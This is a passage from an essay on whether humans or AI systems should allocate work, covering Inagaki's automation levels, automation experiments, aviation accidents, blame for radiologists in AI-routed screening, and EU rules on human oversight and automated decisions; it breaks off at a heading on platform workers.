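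In the claims office, an AI at level 6 might send the head of claims a list of 1,000 proposed allocations and put them into effect an hour later, leaving him 3.6 seconds for each. Moving to level 5 would formally restore his final authority, but he would still have to approve 1,000 allocations without time to read the claims.

Inagaki considers the principle that humans should have final authority reasonable, but denies that it is right in every situation. He thinks designers need mathematical models, simulations and experiments to decide who should have authority, because general discussion can't settle it. In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (2012), Inagaki and Sheridan describe the correctness of the principle as "context dependent".

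### An engine alert during take-off

Inagaki's main example is an aircraft that is speeding down the runway when an engine-failure alert goes off. The crew must either stop or take off and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and to continue the takeoff otherwise. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions.

The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and start slowing down. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or bird strike can feel like an engine failure, so the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate.

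Inagaki compared the expected losses when the pilot decides and when the computer does. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the better choice depends on the aircraft's speed. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts are false. The computer stops the aircraft at every alert. The pilot recognises all the false alerts but reacts late to 20 of the 90 real failures.

| | Far below V1 | Almost at V1 |
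|---|---|---|
| Cost of one unnecessary stop | 10 | 30 |
| Cost of one late stop | 1 | 200 |
| Total if the computer decides (10 unnecessary stops) | 100 | 300 |
| Total if the pilot decides (20 late stops) | 20 | 4,000 |

In this version, the computer should decide when

$$n_{\text{late}} \, C_{\text{late}} > n_{\text{false}} \, C_{\text{stop}}$$

where $n_{\text{late}}$ and $n_{\text{false}}$ are the numbers of late reactions and false alerts, and $C_{\text{late}}$ and $C_{\text{stop}}$ are the costs of a late stop and an unnecessary one. At low speed a moment's hesitation does little harm, so the pilot's better judgement is worth waiting for. Near V1 the same hesitation could put the aircraft off the end of the runway.

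In Inagaki's full model, too, the pilot should have authority when the plane is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the plane is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, it depends on the situation. Inagaki also considered keeping the pilot in charge and replacing the "engine failure" message with "go" or "abort", so that the pilot wouldn't have to interpret the warning. In an experiment he ran with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

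This is a good argument against giving humans the final say over every decision. It applies less to the claims office, which has hours to allocate each claim. The office's difficulty is the number of claims, which the head of claims can handle by setting a policy.

Somebody also has to decide how much weight to give a late stop and an unnecessary one before the calculation can start. Different measures of success can favour different arrangements. Inagaki describes simulations of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant in which level 6 was fastest and level 7 put the least mental load on the operators. Even with better results, nobody could choose between the levels without first deciding whether speed or workload mattered more.

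### Experiments on who should start the switch

In Inagaki's review of early laboratory studies, neither people nor automated systems were clearly better at deciding how to divide the work. In one study, people managed resources better when they decided for themselves when to automate another task. In others, leaving the decision to people worked less well when workload changed suddenly, and tired people were less likely to turn on automation that would have helped them.

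*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues for NASA, compares adaptive (machine-initiated) and adaptable (human-initiated) automation more directly. Students did several flight-based tasks at once, keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick, balancing fuel between tanks and watching gauges for faults. A computer could take over the joystick task for short periods.

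In the first experiment, the computer decided when to automate the task, using electrical signals from the student's scalp as a rough measure of engagement. In the second, students pressed a key to automate the task for ten seconds. Each experiment also had a control group whose members received the same sequence of switches between manual and automatic control as someone in the main group but had no influence over it.

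| | Mental workload | Error in balancing fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Computer decides from the student's brain signals | 58.6 | 159.8 |
| Control group for the first experiment | 63.3 | 146.3 |
| Student decides by pressing a key | 73.5 | 182.8 |
| Control group for the second experiment | 60.5 | 127.7 |

Workload was the only significant difference between the students whose brain signals controlled the automation and those who pressed a key. Their performance and their awareness of what the instruments showed did not detectably differ.

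Judging by the control groups, most of the machine's advantage seems to have come from sparing people the decision about when to switch, and little from making that decision well. Students who pressed the key did significantly worse at balancing fuel, and felt a heavier workload, than students who got the same help at the same moments without asking, so deciding when to switch was apparently extra work. But brain signals were not clearly a better guide than somebody else's schedule. The first experiment found no significant overall difference between its two groups, although students inclined to trust automation too much had poor awareness of the instruments when the schedule was not their own.

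That weakens the case for asking a busy assessor to choose claim by claim, but it doesn't apply to a head of claims who sets a threshold once a month, because he isn't settling claims at the same time. The experiments were also small, with 36 students analysed in each, and Bailey and colleagues note that ten seconds may have been a poor length for the automated periods. Most of the students who could press the key kept the joystick themselves about 93 per cent of the time.

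*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) describes a similar comparison in which 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. For one group, the robot ran at a fixed speed. For another, it adjusted its speed to how close the person was. People in the third group could change the speed with buttons, and did so about once on average.

| | Time per gearbox cycle | Absorption in the work | Task demands |
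|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed | 446 seconds | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Robot adjusts its speed | 320 seconds | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Person adjusts the speed | 381 seconds | 6.9 | 2.5 |

The automatic robot was significantly faster than the one people controlled, but the researchers caution against concluding much from this, because the robot's speed was what they varied. People with buttons felt significantly more autonomy than people with the fixed robot. The button and automatic groups did not clearly differ in autonomy, perhaps because people in the automatic group realised that they could influence the robot by moving. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference. No tasks were reassigned, so this is evidence about controlling the pace of work more than about who does it.

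The trigger for a switch may matter as much as who starts it. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reports experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which neither user-controlled nor automatic switching had a clear advantage in performance. People who controlled the switching were more confident and managed the system more actively. Those whose automation intervened when their performance dropped sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson suggests that people may worry about being "taken over" when they falter. An assessor whose AI took claims away after each mistake might have a similar worry.

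### Letting one side propose and the other approve

Designers can split the decision between the person and the computer. In Clamann (2003), *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, 40 people did a simulated air traffic control task while a computer either suggested or imposed changes to the division of work. During the automated periods, people performed significantly better when the computer had only suggested the change. Clamann had expected the extra step of accepting suggestions to hurt performance on the more demanding kinds of task, but found no sign of that.

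In *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (2013), Li, Sarter and colleagues had a machine choose the level of automation for a simulated robotic arm, and operators could override it when they saw the need and had the time. In routine situations this improved performance and reduced workload, and operators preferred it to a fixed allocation or one the machine controlled alone. But the researchers attribute most of the benefit to operators' excessive use of high levels of automation, so sharing authority may have contributed little.

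After combining 35 studies, Johnson also recommends letting the machine allocate the work, with a quick human override. On average, changing the allocation during the work produced a moderate improvement in performance and a larger reduction in workload. However, these averages don't show whether people or machines should start the change, because they pool both kinds of system and compare them with fixed automation or manual work.

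These experiments suggest that a person who is already busy should not have to make every switch, and that being able to refuse a proposal does not necessarily make results worse. They do not show that either humans or AI systems allocate work better in general.

### When a machine takes control from a pilot

Aviation is a hard test for the principle of human authority because lives can depend on a few seconds. When another aircraft is dangerously close, a collision-avoidance system called TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, and pilots are supposed to start within five seconds. They may still disregard the instruction if they are certain it is wrong, and TCAS cannot move the aircraft itself, so Inagaki puts the system at level 4.

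Some combat aircraft have a system that goes further. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot doesn't respond forcefully, it takes control and flies the aircraft clear. This is level 6, which breaks the principle, but leaving the final decision to a pilot who may be unconscious would not protect anyone. Inagaki similarly argues in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour of the Driver?* (2011) that a car's assistance system sometimes needs to take over from the driver.

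A 1995 crash shows what can go wrong when automation can't override a pilot's setting. The crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted at once to a warning that they were too close to the ground. But they had forgotten to retract the speed brake after extending it during the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki thinks a mechanism that retracted the brake when the pilots applied full thrust could have saved them. It would have overridden their earlier setting to help them climb, which they were plainly trying to do.

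In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He decided to land anyway and pushed the aircraft down, while the autopilot pushed harder to bring it up. He knew which mode the autopilot was in but didn't follow the correct procedure for cancelling it. He had the authority to stop the autopilot but couldn't use it effectively in time.

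The computer in the ground-collision system reacts faster than the pilot, which is a good reason to let it take over. But it can do so only because people installed it to handle one kind of emergency, and they can remove it if it starts pulling aircraft up when it shouldn't. Its good record gives them a reason to keep it but doesn't take away their right to remove it.

### Arguments that do not depend on results

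So far the question has been which arrangement works better. Some people would object to machine allocation even if it worked perfectly.

Their first reason is workers' autonomy, which includes the freedom to plan tasks, choose their order and decide how to do them. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* cites several psychological theories that treat autonomy as a basic need or an important resource at work. People can also value autonomy for its own sake. In that case, a survey showing that workers feel free would not be enough to establish that they are free.

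Employees rarely chose their own tasks before AI. At an insurer, for example, the head of claims assigned the work, and an assessor who disliked liability claims still had to settle them. If a manager can assign her a claim without violating her autonomy, it is hard to see why software acting for the manager would violate it.

This reply works well against the claim that workers have a general right to divide up the work, but less well against the objection to routing every case individually. A manager who gives an assessor 30 claims on Monday lets her decide which to read first and whether to swap one with a colleague. Software that gives her one claim at a time can take away both choices. An office that wants to respect her autonomy could have the AI choose her 30 claims and let her decide the order and any swaps. Whether workers would prefer this is a separate question.

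A second argument is that people are entitled to take direction from someone who can give them reasons. If an assessor receives only fatal accident claims for a month, she can ask the head of claims why. He can explain, listen to her objection and change his mind. She can see from an AI's confidence score why the claims went to her, but not whether anyone considered how a month of them would affect her.

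Managers don't always explain their decisions well. Some give no reasons, and some give reasons that hide favouritism. A published threshold may be easier to understand and challenge than a manager's hunch. The assessor can reasonably demand that a person with the power to change the arrangement answer for it, even if that person didn't allocate each claim. A language model that writes a fluent explanation for every assignment would not meet this demand if nobody could act on her reply.

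The third argument concerns legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision on behalf of the people it affects. Suppose a public benefits agency uses an AI to decide which applicants get a human caseworker. The agency answers to elected politicians, but the software vendor doesn't. If the agency accepts the vendor's threshold for assigning caseworkers, the vendor has in effect set public policy. In medicine, part of the right to decide belongs to the profession, which sets standards for who may read a scan and when a second opinion is necessary.

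Professions also have their own interests, and radiologists might defend double reading partly because it gives them work. A division of work can be legitimate without a person deciding each assignment. Some courts assign cases to judges at random, and people accept this because a legitimate authority adopted the procedure for good reasons. An authority could adopt machine allocation in the same way, but it would have to understand and approve the rule, which is hard when an agent allocates work without a stated rule.

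### One claim or the whole arrangement

All three arguments support human authority over the arrangement more strongly than over each case. People with authority over the arrangement can change the threshold, take back a category of claims or switch the AI off, even if the AI decides who handles each claim. The ten-level scale measures only authority over individual cases, so an office could run its AI at level 7 and still be free to end the arrangement.

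Results affect the case for each kind of authority differently. Letting people overrule each allocation can measurably worsen results, as with the participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment who were certain but wrong. An AI's good record with a certain kind of claim can be enough reason to let it allocate those claims without approval, even if the law gives customers a right to human review. To that extent, the second premise is sound.

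Evidence that an AI allocates work better than people do does not justify giving up the power to end the arrangement. That evidence always comes from a particular AI, a particular mix of cases and somebody's choice of what to measure, and any of these can change. An office that gave up this power because of last year's results could do nothing if this year's were worse.

People can also misuse this power. The head of claims might switch off a good system after one embarrassing mistake, much as one of the quiz teams muted its AI too readily. The office could guard against that, while still leaving the decision with people, by requiring him to check the error rates first or get a colleague's agreement, except in an emergency.

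The person who holds this power must also be able to use it, and the pilot at Nagoya could not. If the office lets most of its assessors go because the AI is settling claims, the head of claims can still switch the AI off, but too few people will be left to do the work.

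## Who is blamed when an AI chose the person who handled the case

When a case goes wrong, the person who handled it has her name on the file, while the person who set the allocation policy may never have seen it. If machine allocation often leads to people being blamed unfairly, that is a harm accuracy figures don't measure. It would count against the third premise, that the change does no harm that outweighs its benefits.

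### Air France 447 and the moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming this person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot had flown the easy part of the route, but it disconnected because it needed airspeed readings. Two junior pilots then had to fly the hardest part by hand, with little practice at it. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

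The pilots made a basic mistake, because the way out of a stall is to lower the nose. But the stall warning stopped when the angle of the wings was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. Airbus knew that the airspeed sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. The official investigation described several causes, including training and the design of the warnings, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

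In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it could not establish that their mistakes caused the crash. The appeal judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies are appealing, so the verdict is not final, and Airbus (2026) notes that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019. The court also went further than Elish, who counts the pilots' actions among the causes. Still, the case shows that courts can move blame away from the nearest human, although this conviction came 17 years after the crash.

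Elish chose accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common moral crumple zones are. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians could learn of the error only from patients who felt pain, and the press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer.

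### Misplaced blame, deserved blame and no blame

Suppose a screening AI gives a woman's mammogram a risk score of 3 out of 10, so one radiologist reads it instead of two. The radiologist sees nothing suspicious and clears the woman, and 14 months later a doctor diagnoses breast cancer. Who deserves blame depends on what happened:

- The radiologist may have skipped some of the images. That is ordinary negligence, and she deserves blame for it.
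- The sign of cancer may have been faint, and a second reader might well have caught it. If the hospital blames only the radiologist, who read carefully at the pace it set, she is a moral crumple zone.
- The AI may have scored an obvious tumour as low-risk because of a fault that careful testing would not have revealed, and the radiologist may have read it under conditions in which nobody could be expected to see it. If nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm that seems to call for an answer, there is a responsibility gap.

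Often no one is at fault. In the Swiss study, about two thirds of the interval cancers had left no visible sign on the earlier mammogram.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that AI agents make responsibility gaps more likely because no single person controls every step that leads to a harm. But they also trace each failure back to people who trained the system, set its permissions and approved its use. So in many of their cases somebody is to blame, but it is hard to find out who. Elish argues that the nearest operator may take the blame in the meantime.

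To see where negligence begins, Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses a formula from American law. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a second look at a mammogram takes £3 worth of the radiologist's time, and missing a cancer does £60,000 worth of harm. Skipping the second look is negligent only if it would catch a missed cancer more than once in 20,000 examinations. In MASAI, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000 examinations scored 1 to 7. If a first look misses one in ten of the visible cancers, a second look at these examinations would catch at most one in 45,000. On these figures the radiologist was not negligent to move on.

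The programme can use the same calculation to defend its decision not to pay for a second reader. So a woman can be harmed by a missed cancer without anyone having been negligent, even though the programme knew in advance that it would miss a few. Whoever chose to accept those misses can still be asked to justify the choice.

### How routing can put blame in the wrong place

An AI that keeps the easy cases makes the people who get the rest look worse than they are. In the claims office where the AI kept 600 high-confidence claims, it got 12 of them wrong, while the assessors got 60 of their 400 wrong. The AI would have got 125 of those 400 wrong, so the assessors prevented more than half of those errors. But an auditor who compared the error rates of 2 and 15 per cent might blame the assessors. This applies more to the radiologists who read the examinations scored 10. It does not explain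 the position of the lone radiologist, because her examination was an easy one.

The score of 3 led her to expect a normal mammogram. If it made her less suspicious, it worked as MASAI's researchers intended, but the lapse will look like hers. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

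She may also have had no say in how many mammograms she read. At 50 an hour she has 72 seconds for each, and a programme that saves time by removing second readers could fill that time with more first readings. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists too little time, too little power and unrealistic expectations as failures of the process, and fatigue as a failure of the human. A heavy schedule can cause fatigue, so a failure of the process can lead to a failure of the human. If she misses a cancer at the end of a long session, the record may show that she was tired but not who planned the session. She can't blame the schedule if she set her own pace.

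If the AI had cleared the examination by itself, there would have been no reader to blame, but the patient could still have had a remedy. Medsker and Virmani describe a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer C$812. A screening programme could similarly be held responsible for the examinations its AI clears. If it also had a duty radiologist sign off 500 of them at once without looking at any, the public could blame her, but patients would be no better protected.

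### What mock jurors blame radiologists for

Experiments suggest that an AI's low score would not make people blame the lone radiologist more. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Participants read about a radiologist who missed either bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist used an AI, whether the AI found the problem and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. For the brain bleed, the results included these:

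| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The lone radiologist's case resembles the second row, since neither she nor the AI suspected cancer. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, report that blame in this condition did not differ significantly from blame without an AI. Radiologists received more blame when they had disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right.

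That penalty could change how radiologists work. In MASAI, radiologists recalled fewer than half of the women whom the AI flagged as extra high risk. Radiologists who feared being sued for overruling the AI might have recalled the rest. One of Bernstein's co-authors makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that patients would face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

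The same group tested a possible solution in 2026. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it. It isn't clear whether participants gave credit for looking twice or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Either way, a programme that used AI to reduce the number of readings would have to add some back. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice reduces blame when the AI misses the problem too, as it did in the lone radiologist's case.

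People also penalise doctors for disagreeing with an AI about treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

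The patient in the story had ovarian cancer and received either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Americans rated the standard dose 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it, and 5.03 when the doctor chose it against the AI's advice. For the non-standard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Following the AI therefore raised the rating of the same treatment by about 0.4 points. The German results were less consistent. Following the AI made a significant difference to German adults only for the standard dose, and to German physicians only for the non-standard dose.

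All of these participants judged short written stories, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues collected their answers in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. More importantly for the question of AI assigning work, participants were not told that an AI had decided who would read the scan or had removed a second reader. Jurors who learned that might excuse the lone radiologist, or they might expect her to take more care because she was alone.

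### The care a lone reader still owes

The woman whose cancer the radiologist missed could reply that how the programme routed her mammogram is not her concern. She was owed a careful reading, and a trained radiologist agreed to give her one. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* takes this view of the law, holding radiologists responsible for their interpretations whether or not they rely on AI. The radiologist also saw the images, which the person who set the cut-off did not. If a low score excused a careless reading, there would be little point in having a radiologist read the mammogram.

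This is a good argument against excusing her for missing an obvious tumour. But even a careful radiologist misses some cancers. Suppose a competent radiologist would spot this tumour 60 per cent of the time. One reader would miss it 40 per cent of the time, while two independent readers would both miss it 16 per cent of the time. The difference of 24 percentage points comes from the decision to use one reader, and she could not have removed it by being as careful as a competent radiologist normally is.

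To find out whether she was careless, the hospital could mix the mammogram with ordinary ones and give them to ten other radiologists, with the same scores and the same time per image. She was probably careless if nine of them found the tumour, but her miss was an ordinary one if only five did. This test is fairer than asking an expert who already knows where the tumour is. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors can see an abnormality once someone points it out, and then find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it.

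The careless radiologist and the programme would both be at fault if the programme had set a pace at which most radiologists miss visible tumours.

### Moving responsibility to the people with control

The programme could name the person who chose the cut-off and record what evidence that person used and how many missed cancers they expected. Htin would go further and treat an organisation as negligent if it relies on a human check without designing the work around human limits or training people for the AI's failures. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, notes that doctors have traditionally been liable and argues that the law must now also consider developers, manufacturers and healthcare organisations. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41 per cent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and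 another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. If many organisations share responsibility, each could blame the others, so someone should be responsible for each decision.

Making the employer pay would help the patient most directly, especially if she did not have to prove negligence, but it would not necessarily protect the radiologist. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The driver may have been watching a television show, so she was not blameless, but the settlement did not divide the blame between her and the company. A hospital that wanted to protect its radiologists would also have to promise not to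 discipline them for ordinary misses.

Logs can help show who controlled what. Medsker and Virmani want systems to record their actions as they happen, because an AI's later explanation may be false. For the mammogram, a useful log would include the score, the cut-off, the software version, the reason for assigning one reader and the number of examinations in that session. It should also include the AI's error rates, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew those rates. A hospital could also use the log against the radiologist, for example by showing that she spent only 20 seconds on the images. To be fair to her, the log must also show how much time the schedule allowed.

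A right to refuse or hand back a case gives the radiologist some control before anything goes wrong. Medsker and Virmani argue that the authority to say no has to be built into the system, along with enough information and time to use it. A button that sent any mammogram to a second reader would do this with little extra work. In the MASAI figures for the first 40,000 women, about 36,800 examinations each went to only one radiologist. If radiologists had handed back 2 per cent of these, the programme would have needed about 740 extra readings and still avoided 98 per cent of the second readings it avoided without the button.

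The button would help with mammograms that worried her, but not with a cancer she never noticed. It might even make her position worse, because a lawyer could ask why she didn't press it. It would also protect her very little if the hospital criticised radiologists who pressed it often, or if no second reader was free.

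## What the law requires when a machine assigns work

Three European Union laws give people some rights over how machines assign work. These rights are harder to withdraw than an employer's permission, such as a hospital's policy of letting radiologists hand back mammograms. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits fully automated decisions about people. The Platform Work Directive protects people who get their work through apps such as Uber. None of these laws forbids machines from assigning work, so the practical questions are when they apply and what a person can then demand.

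### When a router counts as high-risk

The AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. In employment, point 4 of Annex III lists these as systems used for hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring or evaluating people's performance, and allocating tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that task allocation is included because complex, visible or lucrative assignments can lead to promotion, while a steady supply of repetitive ones can prevent it.

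Suppose the claims office is choosing between two routers. One estimates only how hard each claim is and assigns the claim to the next free assessor. The other also models each assessor's past errors. The Commission's draft treats availability, location and required professional qualifications as neutral criteria, and punctuality, response times, reliability measures and performance ratings as personal ones. For the claims office, this distinction gives roughly the following results.

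| What the router uses to choose an assessor | High-risk under point 4? |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the claim, and who is free | No |
| A qualification that the claim requires | No |
| The average error rate of all assessors | Probably not |
| Each assessor's own past errors | Yes |
| How quickly each assessor responds, or how often she declines claims | Yes |

The average error rate is a less certain case because the office calculates it from individual decisions. But the router treats all the assessors alike, so it doesn't allocate claims based on any one person's behaviour. If the office used the same software to rank the assessors, the software would be high-risk because evaluating performance is listed separately, whether or not it affects who gets which claim.

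The classification would still apply if the head of claims approved every allocation. The European Commission reasons that adding a human doesn't change what a system is for. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never ones that profile people, and predicting an assessor's errors is profiling. Putting the error model in one program and the allocation in another wouldn't help either, because the draft treats connected components, including AI agents that work together, as a single system if their combined purpose is high-risk.

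One of the draft's examples resembles the claims office. A law firm's AI collects each associate's billing hours, turnaround times, responsiveness to emails and participation in firm activities, and combines them into a score that it uses to allocate client matters. The Commission considers this high-risk because it affects the associates' present work and their careers. By contrast, an AI that tells couriers where demand will probably be high is not allocating tasks if they can ignore the information without any penalty or record of having done so.

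This boundary gives the office heavier duties if its router judges each assessor separately, even though such a router can be more accurate than one that uses an average. The office may still use it, because high-risk systems are legal, but has to do more to justify and supervise it. The extra duties make sense because an assessor who was ill for part of last year may have a poor record that is not a good guide to her current work, and a router that relies on that record could keep her from the claims that would improve it.

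The boundary is less convincing as a measure of how much a router changes people's work. A router that assigns claims only by difficulty could leave the assessors with nothing but hard ones. Everybody's job would change, but the system would stay outside point 4 because it used no personal information. The test concerns the information used to assign work, so an office that wanted to protect its assessors' jobs would need some other rule.

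The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) won't bind the courts even once it is final. It acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the vendor and the employer must do

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns human oversight. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the software vendor, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

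- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use such a system. As a deployer, the insurer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it uses the system in the workplace.

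These rules don't require anyone to approve each allocation. A router that assigns work first and informs a person afterwards could satisfy Article 14 if that person understood the allocations well enough to judge them and could reverse them in time. A router that gave people no role would not comply. The Act therefore mainly protects people's authority to correct and stop the arrangement, which is also the kind of human authority with the strongest case.

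Article 14 sets no minimum time for oversight and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Still, an insurer that gave the head of claims only a few seconds to veto each allocation would have a weak argument that he could oversee the system effectively.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for all the uses in Annex III. The legislators delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, which can include medical devices such as mammography software.

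Under the same regulation, if a private insurer installs a high-risk router before December 2027, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. For insurers, a lot may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change, because a router needs retraining when the claims change or new assessors arrive. If it doesn't count, an insurer could run an old system for years without owing its assessors the oversight that Article 14 describes.

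### Whether routing is itself a decision about someone

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

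If the AI in the claims office refuses a £20,000 claim for storm damage and nobody reads the claim, Article 22 very probably applies. The case is harder if the AI passes the claim to an assessor and she refuses it, because a human then makes the final decision and the AI's choice of assessor may look like an administrative step.

The Court of Justice considered a similar gap between a machine's output and the final decision in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked the agency for information about her score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract with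 the person. Otherwise people would not be fully protected, because the lender couldn't explain how the agency had calculated the score and the agency could deny having decided anything.

Suppose the router passes on the storm claim with only a note that the AI was unsure, and the assessor reads the claim and forms her own view. Her refusal then doesn't draw strongly on anything the AI produced. If the router also attaches a proposed answer of "refuse", and assessors accept 99 per cent of such proposals after a few seconds, the AI has in practice decided the claim. In their guidance on Article 22, data protection authorities similarly don't count a token human gesture as human involvement. The routing is the same in both cases, which differ in what the assessor receives and what she does with it.

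Routing can also have a significant effect before anyone makes a final decision. In its AI Act guidelines, the European Commission treats an AI that flags sickness-benefit applications for investigation as high-risk, even though a human case handler then takes over, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. It takes the same view of an AI whose assessment determines whether an outside body examines an application for healthcare, even if a case handler decides to forward it. So the benefits agency that uses an AI to choose which applicants get a human caseworker would probably have a high-risk system. The insurer's router would not be high-risk on this ground, because the insurance part of Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not settling storm-damage claims.

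An office could reduce its difficulties with Article 22 by letting the AI approve claims in full but never refuse them, since few customers would contest a full payment. People would set this rule by the category of the AI's output, so every doubtful or negative case would go to an assessor however confident the AI was. This would take more of the assessors' time, and it would protect customers only if the assessors really examined the claims the AI would have refused.

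The main obstacle for workers is the requirement that a decision have a significant effect. A salaried assessor who gets one more liability claim than her colleague is not much affected. But suppose a freelance assessor earns £20 per claim and usually gets 30 claims a week. If the router lowers its estimate of her reliability and sends her 10, her weekly income falls from £600 to £200. Each missing claim costs her only £20, so the effect seems trivial if each allocation is judged separately. The SCHUFA reasoning suggests looking at the score that produces them all. That would extend the judgment, which concerned a score that one company sold to another, but workers would face much the same gap in protection if nobody had to answer for the score.

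### What platform workers can demand

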